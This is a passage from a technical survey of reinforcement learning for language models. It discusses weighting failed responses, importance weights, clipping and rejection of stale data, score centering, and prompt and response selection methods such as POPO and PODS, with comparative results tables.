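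Penalizing a wrong response can teach a model correct answers because most of the probability removed from that response goes to the model's next most plausible answers. This works only if good answers are among them. Zhu and colleagues recommend putting extra weight on failures for models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen. Reinforcing a correct response takes probability from every alternative, including other correct solutions.

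Zhu and colleagues also point out that training on failures stops when the model no longer makes them. This happens because the responses they train on come from the model in training. Training on stored failures could continue after the model had stopped making them, so their result doesn't support training on old failures alone. In the loss they analyse, the penalty on a token also shrinks in proportion to the token's probability, much as it does under TOPR's importance weight.

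Failures even have opposite effects on entropy in the two settings. Zhu and colleagues found that training on failures kept entropy close to the untrained model's, while training on successes reduced it quickly. *EAPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern for open-ended question answering, where more weight on failures gave higher entropy, longer responses and better protection against collapse. Training on only successes or only failures hurt performance. But in the off-policy runs of Arnal and colleagues, a higher baseline, which puts more weight on failures, made entropy fall faster. With stored data, the attraction to a varied older policy helps preserve diversity, and a higher baseline weakens that attraction.

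Which failures the model sees also matters. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that during a critical phase of training, one more wrong example could improve accuracy ten times as much as one more correct example. Plausible wrong answers helped far more than other wrong answers. This fits TOPR's rule, since a mistake the model might still make has a much higher importance weight than one it has stopped making.

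### How much weight failures should get

One number makes these methods comparable: the share of the total weight that goes to successes, before any importance weights. With rewards of +1 and −1, a fraction p of correct responses and a baseline b, the share is

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 + b)].

A baseline equal to the mean reward always gives 50%.

Le Roux and colleagues varied the successes' share of the weight from 1% to 100% on GSM8K, using one set of 50,000 responses with 10% correct and another with 50% correct. TOPR did best on both sets when successes had 10–20% of the weight, and accuracy fell markedly when their share exceeded 50%. The optimum was similar on MATH. A 15% share requires a baseline of 0.7 for the half-correct set, whose mean reward is 0, and about −0.23 for the other set, whose mean is −0.8. In both cases the best baseline is well above the mean, where Arnal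 and colleagues saw their models collapse.

| Method | Responses | Do penalties on unlikely failures fade? | Successes' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, successes weighted by 0.1 | Fresh | Yes | About 15% |
| TOPR at its best | Old | Yes | 10–20% |
| Group mean as baseline | Either | Only with fresh responses | 50% |
| AsymRE with an offset of −0.1 | Old | No | 55% |
| Liu and colleagues, failures weighted by 0.2 | Old | No | 83% |

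The first figure assumes that 63% of responses are correct, which is the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on test problems, and the AsymRE figure assumes that half are. The experiments use different models and measures, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. A large majority of the weight can go to failures without causing collapse if the penalty on a failure shrinks as the failure becomes unlikely, but even an equal split can cause collapse if the penalty doesn't shrink.

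The same principle can guide the choice of data. In a multi-round experiment, Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 responses per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen failures. They call this Anna Karenina sampling, after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. It raised GSM8K accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, when correct responses were still too rare to discard any.

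The squared loss that Sakhi and colleagues studied limits penalties in another way, by giving each failure a target probability above zero. They argue that off-policy methods of this kind work because they are pessimistic, meaning that they aim for a more cautious policy than their derivation suggests. At the target policy, the ratio ρ = π(y)/μ(y) satisfies

log ρ + κρ = A/β,

where A is the advantage, β is the strength of the pull toward the behaviour policy and κ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If κ is zero, this is the usual exponential formula. A negative κ makes the target more extreme, and small errors in the advantage can then have very large effects. Lowering the baseline to the mean minus β, as in the version that stayed stable in their tests, guarantees that κ is at least 1, so the second term holds back responses with high advantages.

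Pessimism is a disadvantage when the rewards are accurate and the samples plentiful. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, the exponential target gives the best response a probability of 55% and the second-best 45%. The pessimistic target gives the best response only 20% and the second-best 79%, with about 0.2% left on the worst. As β shrinks, the pessimistic target approaches 24% for the best and 76% for the second-best, the same mixture that TOPR reached. Both methods end up imitating the above-average responses in proportion to their frequency and advantage. This safely improves on the old data, but further improvement requires new samples.

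Nearly all of this evidence comes from models learning from their own earlier versions. If the failures come from an unrelated model, they may be extremely unlikely under the current policy from the start. TOPR's importance weights for them would then be close to zero, and TOPR would do little more than imitate the other model's successes. Le Roux and colleagues left this case to future work, expecting numerical difficulties.

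Another model's failures can be worth imitating. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 19,000 responses with wrong final answers from an open R1 dataset. The fine-tuned model beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on AIME24, and trailed a model trained on the same number of correct responses by 5–10% across benchmarks. The wrong responses contained useful habits such as self-checking and trying another approach. Penalizing each whole response would have discouraged those habits along with the mistake.

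## When should stale responses be discarded or down-weighted?

A response's importance weight is a better guide than its age when deciding whether to discard or down-weight it. This weight is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Sixty-four small updates may barely change a response's probability, while a few large ones may make it very unlikely. An age limit ignores this difference, and it tends to remove hard prompts because their responses take longest to generate. TOPR uses the importance weight to shrink the penalty on an old failed response as the current policy moves away from it, but the same weight can be applied to every response, whatever its reward.

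### Four tools on the same three responses

In the three-response example with a uniform current policy, the importance weights are 1.11 for the worst response, 0.56 for the second-best and 3.33 for the best. Suppose the baseline stays at 0.58, the mean reward of the data.

*Full importance weights* multiply each response's contribution by these numbers. As in case (a), repeated updates then lead to the best response on average, but individual updates are noisy because a small group often doesn't include that response.

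*Truncated weights* cap the ratio. With a cap of 2, the best response's weight falls from 3.33 to 2 and the other two weights stay the same. This prevents any single response from dominating a batch, but the update under-represents the best response.

*Clipping*, as in PPO and GRPO, gives some tokens a weight of zero. If we treat each response here as a single token and set ε to 0.2, the best response drops out of the update because it has a positive advantage and a ratio above 1.2, while the other two remain.

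*Rejection* drops a response whenever its ratio falls outside a fixed range, whether its advantage is positive or negative. A range of 0.5 to 2 also removes the best response at the first step.

The table assumes that clipping and rejection keep the ordinary weights for the data they retain. The third column shows how much of the current policy's probability the weighted data represent. The last column shows what happens over repeated updates on the same old data, starting from a uniform policy.

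| Tool | Weight on the best response | Probability represented | Variance of the weights | Where learning ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 3.33 | 100% | 0.67 | Best |
| Truncation at 2 | 2 | 87% | 0.20 | 62% second-best, 38% best |
| Clipping at ±0.2 | 0 | 67% | 0.11 | Stops at 11% worst, 72% second-best, 16% best |
| Rejection outside 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 67% | 0.11 | 80% second-best, 20% best |

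Each reduction in variance also removes some of the update's signal about the best response. This loss is systematic, because a large ratio marks a response that the current policy generates much more often than the old one did. The last three tools all limit the influence of such responses, which biases learning toward what the old policy already did.

Clipping and rejection take the same first step but end with different policies. After 18 steps, clipping has removed all three responses from the update, because the worst has become too unlikely to penalise further and the other two too likely to reinforce further. The policy then stops changing until new responses arrive. Under rejection, the best response re-enters the update whenever its probability falls below 0.2, which is twice its share of the data, so its probability stays near 0.2.

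Truncation also lets the baseline change the expected update, which it cannot do with full weights. Han and Hu (2026) point this out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. As a result, adding a constant to every reward changes what the model learns. In the example, truncation with a baseline of 0.58 raises the best response's logit by 0.096 and the second-best's by 0.085. With a baseline of 0, the increases are 0.044 and 0.111, so the second-best response gains more than the best.

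Truncating a token's weight and zeroing its gradient also differ in how much they let the policy change. Karaman, Rawal and colleagues (2026) write that in mathematical reasoning, PPO-style clipping is stable but slow, while methods that cap the weight and keep the gradient learn faster but less stably.

### What length does to a ratio

A ratio of 3.33 is large for a one-token response but may be unremarkable for one of several thousand tokens, because the ratios for each token are multiplied together. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), part of the documentation of an open-source training library, gives an example in which the current policy makes every token 10% more likely. A ten-token response then has a weight of 2.6, and a 100-token response has a weight of about 13,780. A limit of 5 on the product would keep the short response and discard the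 long one, even though the policy has changed equally at every token of both. The model would therefore learn mainly from short responses.

Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids the product of ratios, whose variance grows very rapidly with response length, but it biases the update. Han and Hu show that this weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a substitute objective, which scores the current policy's next tokens only after prefixes generated by the behaviour policy. According to Li, the bias in the update grows with the square of the response's length multiplied by the largest divergence at any token.

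A third option still makes one decision per response but uses the geometric mean of its token ratios. Both of the responses above then score 1.1. Li lists 0.999 to 1.001 as typical bounds. This range is narrow, but token ratios with a geometric mean of 1.001 multiply to about 2.7 over 1,000 tokens.

The geometric mean of token ratios can hide large changes in opposite directions. For example, ratios of 10 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 1. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the absolute values of the log-ratios and exponentiates the result, which gives this pair a score of 10. With its threshold of 1.02, at most 8.9% of the tokens in an accepted response can have ratios outside 0.8 to 1.28.

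A response whose token ratios cancel may not need to be discarded. Its exact importance weight is 1, so an update that weights the whole response by the product of its ratios would handle it correctly. The case for discarding it is stronger when the update weights tokens separately, as GRPO does, because the ratios then don't offset each other.

Zhang and colleagues compared several rules added to GRPO's ordinary clipping. One of them, from *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rejects a response if the two policies diverge too far at any single position. Another, IcePop, removes only the tokens with extreme ratios. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

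| Extra rule | 4-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Remove tokens with extreme ratios | 36.9% | 57.9% |
| Reject responses by the worst position | 54.8% | 66.9% |
| Reject responses by the geometric mean | 61.6% | 67.3% |
| Reject responses by the mean absolute log-ratio | 63.5% | 70.4% |

Rejecting whole responses helped in every case. Removing tokens hurt in mathematics, but on programming problems it beat using no extra rule by seven points.

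These rules can discard most of a batch. When applied to one unfiltered batch of 1,024 responses, the geometric mean with a threshold of 1.005 rejected 669, and the mean absolute log-ratio with a threshold of 1.02 rejected 863. Discarding more responses did not reliably improve results. The worst-position rule rejected more responses during training than the mean absolute log-ratio did, but it produced less accurate models.

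### Clipping without weights

In GRPO the ratio does two jobs. It multiplies each token's gradient, and it determines which tokens clipping silences. Yao and colleagues separated the two. They started from GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and then also removed the multiplication by the ratio, which leaves

g = (1/K) Σᵢ Σₜ (rᵢ − r̄) Mᵢₜ ∇ log π(yᵢₜ).

The inner sum runs over the tokens of response i. The mask Mᵢₜ is 0 for tokens whose gradient is zeroed by clipping and 1 for the rest. Clipping uses separate constants, ε_low and ε_high, for its lower and upper limits.

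They compared the versions on GSM8K with several degrees of staleness. With both clipping limits at 0.2, GRPO and the versions with and without importance weights performed almost identically. Plain REINFORCE, which has neither importance weights nor clipping, collapsed. They concluded that clipping makes GRPO work on stale data and that the importance weights are not essential.

The three-response example is also insensitive to removing the weights. Clipping at 0.2 stops the policy at 12%, 72% and 15% without weights, compared with 11%, 72% and 16% with them. This is partly because clipping limits the ratios. A reinforced token that survives clipping has a ratio of at most 1.2, and a penalised one has a ratio of at least 0.8. Weights can still matter for tokens that have moved the other way, such as a reinforced token whose probability has fallen by half. But if most surviving ratios are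 near 1, multiplying by them changes little. The ablation shows only that weights are dispensable when the clip is tight.

Yao and colleagues then widened the limits to (0.6, 2.0) for the version without weights, so that training reinforced a token until its probability had tripled and penalised one until its probability had fallen to 40% of the original. Learning was faster and just as stable wherever the generator was still being updated. They saw similar patterns when training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to use tools.

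The exception was a stress test in which every response came from the initial model, where a wider range made learning faster but less stable. This fits the role of clipping as a limit on how far the policy can move from the data. When new responses keep arriving, the limit moves with the policy, so a wide range only lets each batch change the policy more. Without new responses, a wide range lets the policy move far from the only data it has. In the three-response example, the wide range lets the policy go past its earlier stopping point to 76% second-best and 24% best. This raises the reward from about 0.74 to 0.85, but the second-best response is still the most likely.

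### Weights without clipping

The runs just described tested clipping with weights, clipping alone, and neither, but not weights alone. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests weights alone with REINFORCE Zero, a method from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact. The method multiplies each token's gradient by its ratio, without capping the ratio, clipping, or rejecting samples. Training was stable for 20,000 updates. The experiments used data 2 and 8 updates old in mathematics and 64 updates old in tasks with tools.

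The result holds only if the generation and training programs assign a token the same probability when they hold the same weights. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap between the policies to old weights, whose effect changes smoothly, and to different numerical routines, whose effect fluctuates. In their account, importance weights control the first effect but not the second.

The formula for importance weights treats policy updates and numerical differences the same way. A ratio of 1.3 is the right correction for a token whether an update or a rounding difference produced it. The two probably differ in variance and in how the gaps develop. When the policy moves in small steps, most ratios stay moderate, and generating with newer model weights closes the gap. Numerical differences produce scattered large ratios in every batch, including fresh ones, and synchronising the model weights does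 not remove them.

Other evidence supports treating staleness and rounding error separately. Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, did not collapse when the generator received new weights only every 64 steps, but did collapse when it used low-precision numbers. When rounding rather than training causes a large ratio, clipping discards tokens unnecessarily. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a run of the GLM-5.2 model in which clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens and reward collapsed around step 20. A run in which the generation and training programs matched exactly clipped no tokens and stayed stable.

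The two findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Yao and colleagues found that they could drop the weights if they kept a limit on policy movement, while REINFORCE Zero kept the weights and could drop the limit after removing one source of extreme ratios. Yao and colleagues varied staleness but did not isolate software differences, so their experiments can't show whether plain REINFORCE would have collapsed with matching programs. REINFORCE Zero does not address the fully offline test. A lag of 64 updates is bounded and, with a small learning rate, may change the policy only slightly. In fully offline training, the policy can move arbitrarily far from the fixed data, and token weights are most biased when that distance is large.

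Matching the programs reduces speed, since the fastest routines for generation and for training differ. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it slowed generation by 8.7%. Shen and colleagues report that asynchronous training still processed 2.40 times as many training steps as synchronous training when both used matched programs. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google for on-policy training.

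### Subtracting the pull toward the old policy

Score centering, from Marek and Ryabinin, uses subtraction to correct one effect of the mismatch without removing the mismatch itself. If every response earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, yet the expected update is zero on-policy and nonzero off-policy.

Suppose the only choice is between tokens A and B. The current policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the behaviour policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. In a tabular policy, the gradient with respect to A's logit is +0.5 when the sample is A and −0.5 when it is B. The average over old samples is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, so training raises A's probability only because the behaviour policy sampled it more often. Marek and Ryabinin call this pull toward the behaviour policy *drift*.

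Score centering subtracts the average of 0.1 from every sample's gradient, leaving +0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, which average to zero under the old policy. Using importance weights of 0.83 for A and 1.25 for B instead also gives an average of zero. But truncating B's weight at 1.2 leaves an average of +0.01, which reintroduces some drift.

Subtracting the group's mean reward does not remove drift from long responses. The advantages cancel across the whole group, but the expected advantage is still positive after a promising opening and negative after a mistake. Training then pulls the policy toward the old one after a promising opening and pushes it away after a mistake, whichever token comes next.

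Drift toward a fixed behaviour policy is harmless because it stops once the model matches that policy. Drift becomes dangerous when the generator is a slightly distorted copy of the model in training, because each update moves the model toward the copy and the next synchronisation creates another copy with the same distortion. Marek and Ryabinin tested this by adding noise to the generator's weights while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. Rewards of 1 and 0 without a baseline, which train the model only on successes, gave the only stable training when the set of responses was fixed, but the least stable training when the generator kept receiving new weights. Learning only from successes therefore does not always protect against the effects of off-policy data.

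They also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, using progressively lower numerical precision in the generator. At the mildest setting, even the uncorrected update was stable. When the generator stored its memory of earlier tokens in a 4-bit format, the uncorrected update collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% training accuracy and truncated weights reached 51%. At the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated weights 12%, and every other method less than 5%. The experiments used short responses and deliberately severe mismatch, so the large gap at the harshest setting may not carry over to a well-run system.

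Score centering needs the behaviour policy's probabilities for the possible next tokens, but storing them for only the 128 most likely tokens worked as well as storing them all and added under 1% to the running time.

Score centering does not make old data equivalent to new data, as the three-response example shows. Each response there is a single choice, so subtracting the mean reward has already removed all the drift. Score centering leaves the logit changes at −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042, and the second-best response still wins. The remaining error arises because the responses were sampled in the old policy's proportions, which only some form of weighting can correct. Consistent with this, Marek and Ryabinin found that when the generator was up to 64 steps behind, score centering did better combined with truncated weights, or with weights that drop to zero outside a range, than it did alone.

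Han and Hu reach the corresponding result in theory. Score centering adds nothing when the update uses whole-response weights and the group mean, but with truncated token weights it removes the bias that the group mean alone generally leaves. REINFORCE Zero needs no such correction because its token weights have no ceiling and therefore already have zero drift. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) keeps the centering and adds a penalty for moving away from the behaviour policy, since centering alone does not limit that distance.

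### Rules in practice

The verl library lets engineers combine these tools. It distinguishes three policies: the one that generated the response, a snapshot of the model at the start of training on the batch, and the model as it changes during that batch. A truncated weight corrects for the gap between the first two, and clipping limits how far the third moves from the second. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), the library's practical guide, lists a default ceiling of 2 for the truncated weight, with 1.5 to 5 typical for token weights and 2 to 10 for whole responses. Another mode uses less compute by treating the generating policy as the snapshot and clipping against it directly. It omits the separate weight, which would count the same ratio twice.

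Li warns against the common mistake of recomputing the old probabilities with the training program and treating them as the ones that produced the data. The ratio then equals 1 at the start of each batch, however much the generator's probabilities differ from the training program's, so the correction misses that difference. To avoid this, the generator has to record each token's probability as it samples.

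Li recommends truncation when the data are clean and the mismatch is moderate, because the model still learns something from every response. Li recommends rejection when the mismatch is severe, or when responses with very large weights are probably garbage. The judgement that they are garbage needs checking, because the response with the largest weight in the three-response example was the best one.

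DeepSeek rejects only failures. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of the company's language models, describes a mask that removes response i when two conditions hold:

Aᵢ < 0 and (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ log[μ(yᵢₜ)/π(yᵢₜ)] > δ.

Here Tᵢ is the response's length in tokens and δ is a threshold. The second condition holds when the current policy makes the response's tokens less likely, on average, than the behaviour policy did. The rule therefore stops penalising mistakes that the model has largely stopped making. TOPR's capped weights reduce that penalty gradually, while DeepSeek's mask removes it at once. Because μ is the probability recorded by the generation program, the average reflects both staleness and software differences.

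The reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while very off-policy failures can mislead or destabilise it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports, without figures, that the mask stabilised some otherwise unstable training runs. It applies the mask after computing the advantages, so removing failures makes the remaining advantages sum to a positive number, as in case (c) of the three-response example.

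The same report also describes two ways to reduce the mismatch directly. When the generator samples only from the more likely tokens, the behaviour policy has a smaller support than the policy being trained, which breaks the assumption behind importance weights. DeepSeek therefore records which tokens were available at each step and applies the same restriction during training. For models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks, it also reuses the route chosen during generation when training.

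It is unclear whether masking should spare stale successes. When Zhang and colleagues limited masking to responses with negative advantages, accuracy on AIME problems was 60.28%, compared with 75.63% when masking applied regardless of advantage. This result may not hold for other models and thresholds, but it is evidence against the idea that only stale failures do harm. Reinforcing a stale success can also cause problems because it pulls the model back toward the policy that generated it.

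## Which selection rules have improved training in experiments?

Rules for stale responses are mostly meant to keep training from collapsing. Other selection rules are meant to improve training that already works. They can reduce the compute needed for each update by processing fewer responses, reduce the number of responses that must be generated to reach the same accuracy, or make the final model more accurate. A rule can improve one of these and worsen another, for example by generating four times as many responses and training on only a quarter of them.

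Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for generating training responses more efficiently. For most methods, the papers report only one of two kinds of gain: a system gain (doing the same work faster) or a learning gain (needing less work to learn as much). They report only a system gain for 50 methods, only a learning gain for 17, and both for 12. For the remaining method, the paper claims a gain but gives no figure. Of the 80 methods, 17 choose prompts. The papers report a learning gain for all of these, but the time saved for only five. A large learning gain can save little time, since halving the number of responses doesn't help much if each step still waits for one very long response.

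### Dropping groups that are all right or all wrong

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four responses per problem. Rewards were +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones, and their plain REINFORCE had no baseline. When all four responses are wrong, it lowers the probability of all four, while GRPO gives them zero advantage, so they don't affect the update. Their method, Reinforce-Rej, is REINFORCE with the all-wrong and all-right groups removed. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

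| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Successes only, with importance weights and clipping | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Filtering added 2.5 points to REINFORCE on one model and 4.3 on the other, enough to match GRPO. Xiong and colleagues trained the Llama model with several variants of REINFORCE. Dropping only the groups whose responses were all wrong raised training reward substantially, but dropping only those whose responses were all correct did little. Dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing once both kinds were removed. They conclude that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts with only wrong responses.

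At least with fresh data, the occasional correct response balances the downward pushes from all-wrong groups, so on average these groups do not push the policy in a wrong direction. By the formula of Davis and Recht, dropping all-wrong groups of four changes the slope of the objective from 2 to 2 − (1 − p)³, where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 0.1, about 66% of groups are all wrong, and dropping them reduces the prompt's weight by about 36% without changing the expected direction of its update. The benefit of dropping them therefore probably comes from less noise, or from giving hard prompts less influence.

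The variant that only subtracts the group's mean reward doesn't fit the paper's conclusion. It also gives all-wrong groups zero advantage, but it did not improve reward, and it moved the policy further from the initial model. By the paper's formulas, GRPO differs from this variant only in dividing by the standard deviation, which the paper found unimportant. The comparison between REINFORCE and Reinforce-Rej is therefore good evidence that filtering helped, but weaker evidence about why GRPO works.

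Removing groups with identical rewards changes little when training already uses GRPO. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested this on a synthetic counting task with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, fixing the hypotheses and success criteria before training. GRPO reached 78.8% accuracy when trained on 100 prompts of mixed difficulty and 77.8% when trained on only the 73 that the untrained model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, a difference within the noise. During training on the full set, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 26–29% to 61–70%, so GRPO itself filtered out a growing share of the data, but only after the system had generated it.

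### Filling the gaps

DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, replaces groups that provide no training signal. It generates responses for more prompts than it needs and keeps only the groups with both correct and incorrect responses. This gives every update a full batch but can multiply the number of responses it has to generate.

*RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents POPO (Group Prioritized Off-Policy Optimization), which instead generates one ordinary batch, drops the groups with identical rewards, and replaces them with the most recent mixed groups from earlier steps. POPO reuses each stored group whole, with its original advantages, and combines importance weights and clipping in the same way as the verl library. The table shows final accuracy, averaged over the test sets for each task, and training time.

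| Task and model size | GRPO | DAPO | POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 53.8%, 16 h | 55.1%, 30 h | 55.1%, 16 h |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 61.7%, 31 h | 63.2%, 55 h | 63.3%, 34 h |
| Arithmetic puzzles, 3 billion | 51.6%, 2.8 h | 61.5%, 5.6 h | 60.4%, 3.2 h |
| Geometry with diagrams, 3 billion | 44.9%, 6.8 h | 50.6%, 11.2 h | 50.0%, 6.8 h |

POPO reached nearly the same accuracy as DAPO while generating far fewer responses. It used 205,000 responses on the puzzles, compared with DAPO's 877,000, and 492,000 on geometry, compared with 1,438,000. POPO generates as many responses as GRPO but produces a better model. The improvement over GRPO is large on the puzzles and geometry but only 1.3 and 1.6 points in mathematics. Chaudhry found that evaluating the same model again on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, although this was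 on a single test of 300 problems.

Mao and colleagues also changed one part of POPO at a time on the puzzles:

- Filtering GRPO's batches without refilling them barely improved on GRPO.
- Refilling with recent groups regardless of whether their results were mixed made POPO much worse.
- Drawing mixed groups at random from a store ten times the batch size made training collapse.
- Treating the stored groups as if the current model had generated them also made training collapse.

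The filter helps when other informative groups replace the ones it removes, and those replacements must be recent. Ranking stored groups by measured KL divergence gave similar accuracy to taking the newest ones, but took 4.8 hours instead of 3.2. Choosing by age works here because POPO's store never holds more than one batch. If half the groups in each new batch have mixed results, the previous step's mixed groups fill the other half, and the model trains on every mixed group twice. Much of POPO's gain over GRPO may come from this second use.

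Other replay methods limit the age of stored responses or how far the policy has drifted from them. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) stores single responses and prioritises those with large advantages, such as a rare success on a hard prompt or a rare failure on an easy one. It removes responses after a maximum age and includes fresh ones in every update. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) measures how far the current policy has moved from each stored group and blocks groups beyond a threshold. In its mathematics configuration, replayed groups make up a third of each batch. Measuring drift requires an extra pass through the model, but this takes much less computation than generating a new group.

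Another way to generate fewer responses is to test each prompt with a few before generating a full group. Pilot-Commit, the method in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tries three times as many prompts as the update needs, skips those with a trial success rate above 0.75 or below 0.125, and generates the remaining responses only for the prompts it keeps. The next table shows how many responses GRPO and Pilot-Commit each generated before first reaching a target accuracy, usually GRPO's peak.

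| Model size | GRPO's responses relative to Pilot-Commit's, large groups | The same, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.5 times | 1.0 times |
| 4 billion | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 billion | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 14 billion | 1.9 times | 1.0 times |

The large groups had 128 responses for the smallest model and 64 for the others. With a batch of 128 prompts and groups of 64, Pilot-Commit generates 12,288 responses per step and GRPO 8,192, so Pilot-Commit generates fewer in total only by reaching the target in fewer steps. With groups of 16, it generates eight responses in each trial and twice as many as GRPO per step. It must then reach the target in half as many steps to match GRPO's total, which explains why the savings shrink or disappear.

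### Keeping the extremes of a group

Xu and colleagues address the opposite situation, in which responses are cheap to generate and expensive to train on. On their hardware, the generation time per token fell by a factor of 21 when the system generated 512 responses at once instead of 8. Updates ran out of memory above 32 responses per processor. Their method, PODS (Policy Optimization with Down-Sampling), therefore generates n responses per prompt and trains on only m of them. The version they recommend works as follows:

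1. Grade the n responses and sort them by reward.
2. For each k from 0 to m, take the k highest and the m − k lowest, and calculate the variance of their rewards.
3. Keep the set with the largest variance, recompute the mean and standard deviation on it, and make a GRPO update.

The algorithm can skip every other combination because a set with maximum variance never needs a response from the middle. Suppose a set with mean reward μ contains a response with reward r ≤ μ and omits one with a lower reward r′. Swapping them changes the variance by

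(r − r′)/m · [(μ + μ′) − (r + r′)],

where μ′ is the mean after the swap. Since r is at most μ and r′ is at most μ′, this change is never negative. The same argument applies above the mean, and repeated swaps leave only the top and the bottom of the list. Sorting takes most of the time, so the cost grows only slightly faster than n.

In the three-response example, a group of ten in the behaviour policy's proportions contains three worst responses, six second-best and one best. For m = 4, PODS keeps two worst, one second-best and one best, whose mean reward is 0.45. The total coefficients are −0.225 for the worst response, +0.0875 for the second-best and +0.1375 for the best, so the best gains most. The second-best response led before selection because it had six copies, and PODS removed five of them. The result depends on m, because for m = 6 PODS keeps two second-best responses, and their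 total coefficient of +0.122 exceeds the best response's +0.094. About 35% of groups of ten contain no best response.

Xu and colleagues tested PODS in six settings. They measured speed-up as the time GRPO took to reach 99% of its peak accuracy, divided by the time PODS took to reach the same accuracy. In the single-processor settings, they trained only a small set of added parameters.

| Task | Model | Processors | Speed-up |
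|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 1 | 2.0 times |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 | 3.0 times |
| MATH | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1 | 2.0 times |
| Chemistry questions | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1 | 1.8 times |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8 | 1.7 times |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8 | 1.7 times |

The two eight-processor runs give the clearest evidence that less computation per update speeds up training, because both methods generated 512 responses per prompt, and GRPO trained on all of them while PODS trained on 128. On a single processor, PODS generated more responses than GRPO, for example 64 against 16 in the first setting. In the Llama comparison, PODS also used 16 responses per update and GRPO used 8, so selection alone may not explain the speed-up of 3.0. Besides training faster, PODS often reached a higher final accuracy than GRPO.

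In the first setting, Xu and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing responses. Throughout training, maximum-variance selection worked better than random selection, evenly spaced selection, or choosing the highest-reward responses. The comparison with random selection is the most informative because it separates the benefit of the criterion from the benefit of processing fewer responses. Gholipour and colleagues recommend this control for every selection method for that reason.

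The comparison with random selection doesn't show why maximum-variance selection works. Part of the gain may come from balanced groups giving extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. The rewards in these experiments also included points for correct formatting, so the highest- and lowest-reward responses in a group could differ in formatting as well as correctness.

Performance was best with about 64 generated responses and fell beyond 128, because generation became slow and the extra responses added little. The number of responses used in the update made little difference unless it was 4 or less. Xu and colleagues recommend generating two to four times as many responses as the update uses.

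### Learning from saved responses

Saving good responses once and training on them repeatedly could avoid most of the compute used for generation. Chaudhry's experiment tested the simplest version of this idea. The untrained model generated 192 responses for each prompt, and supervised training then imitated the correct ones. GRPO, which samples from the current model at every step, scored 8.4 points higher on easy prompts, 9.2 higher on mixed prompts and 10.9 higher on the 73 selected prompts. On the first two sets, both methods used the same total number of responses. Chaudhry searched for good imitation settings over 27 runs but used a single recipe for GRPO.

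Selecting prompts didn't help imitation either. Training on the 73 selected prompts led to a score 2.7 points lower than training on the full mixed set, although Chaudhry does not conclude that selection hurts. Response selection was the larger problem. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses in the mixed set came from hard prompts, which the untrained model seldom solves. Keeping every correct response therefore trained the model mostly on prompts it could already solve, and the accuracy of its most likely answers hardly changed. Limiting the number of responses per prompt might have narrowed the gap.

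Imitation did much better in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, where training on successes alone came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model. In those experiments, the current model generated new responses at every iteration, to problems from a much larger set. Chaudhry also tried three rounds of imitation, each using responses from the previous round's model, and recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The three rounds also took more optimisation steps, so fresher data may not explain all of the improvement.

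Sheng and colleagues show how much the source of the responses matters. When they repeated the original updates of a finished run on its saved responses, training collapsed, as described earlier. Capping the token importance weights at 2 delayed the collapse until about step 600. They then started again from the untrained model and made one supervised update on each saved batch, in the original order. These updates imitated every response, right or wrong, and used no rewards. The new model followed the original learning curve closely, with an average accuracy gap of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points over 1,000 steps and four benchmarks.

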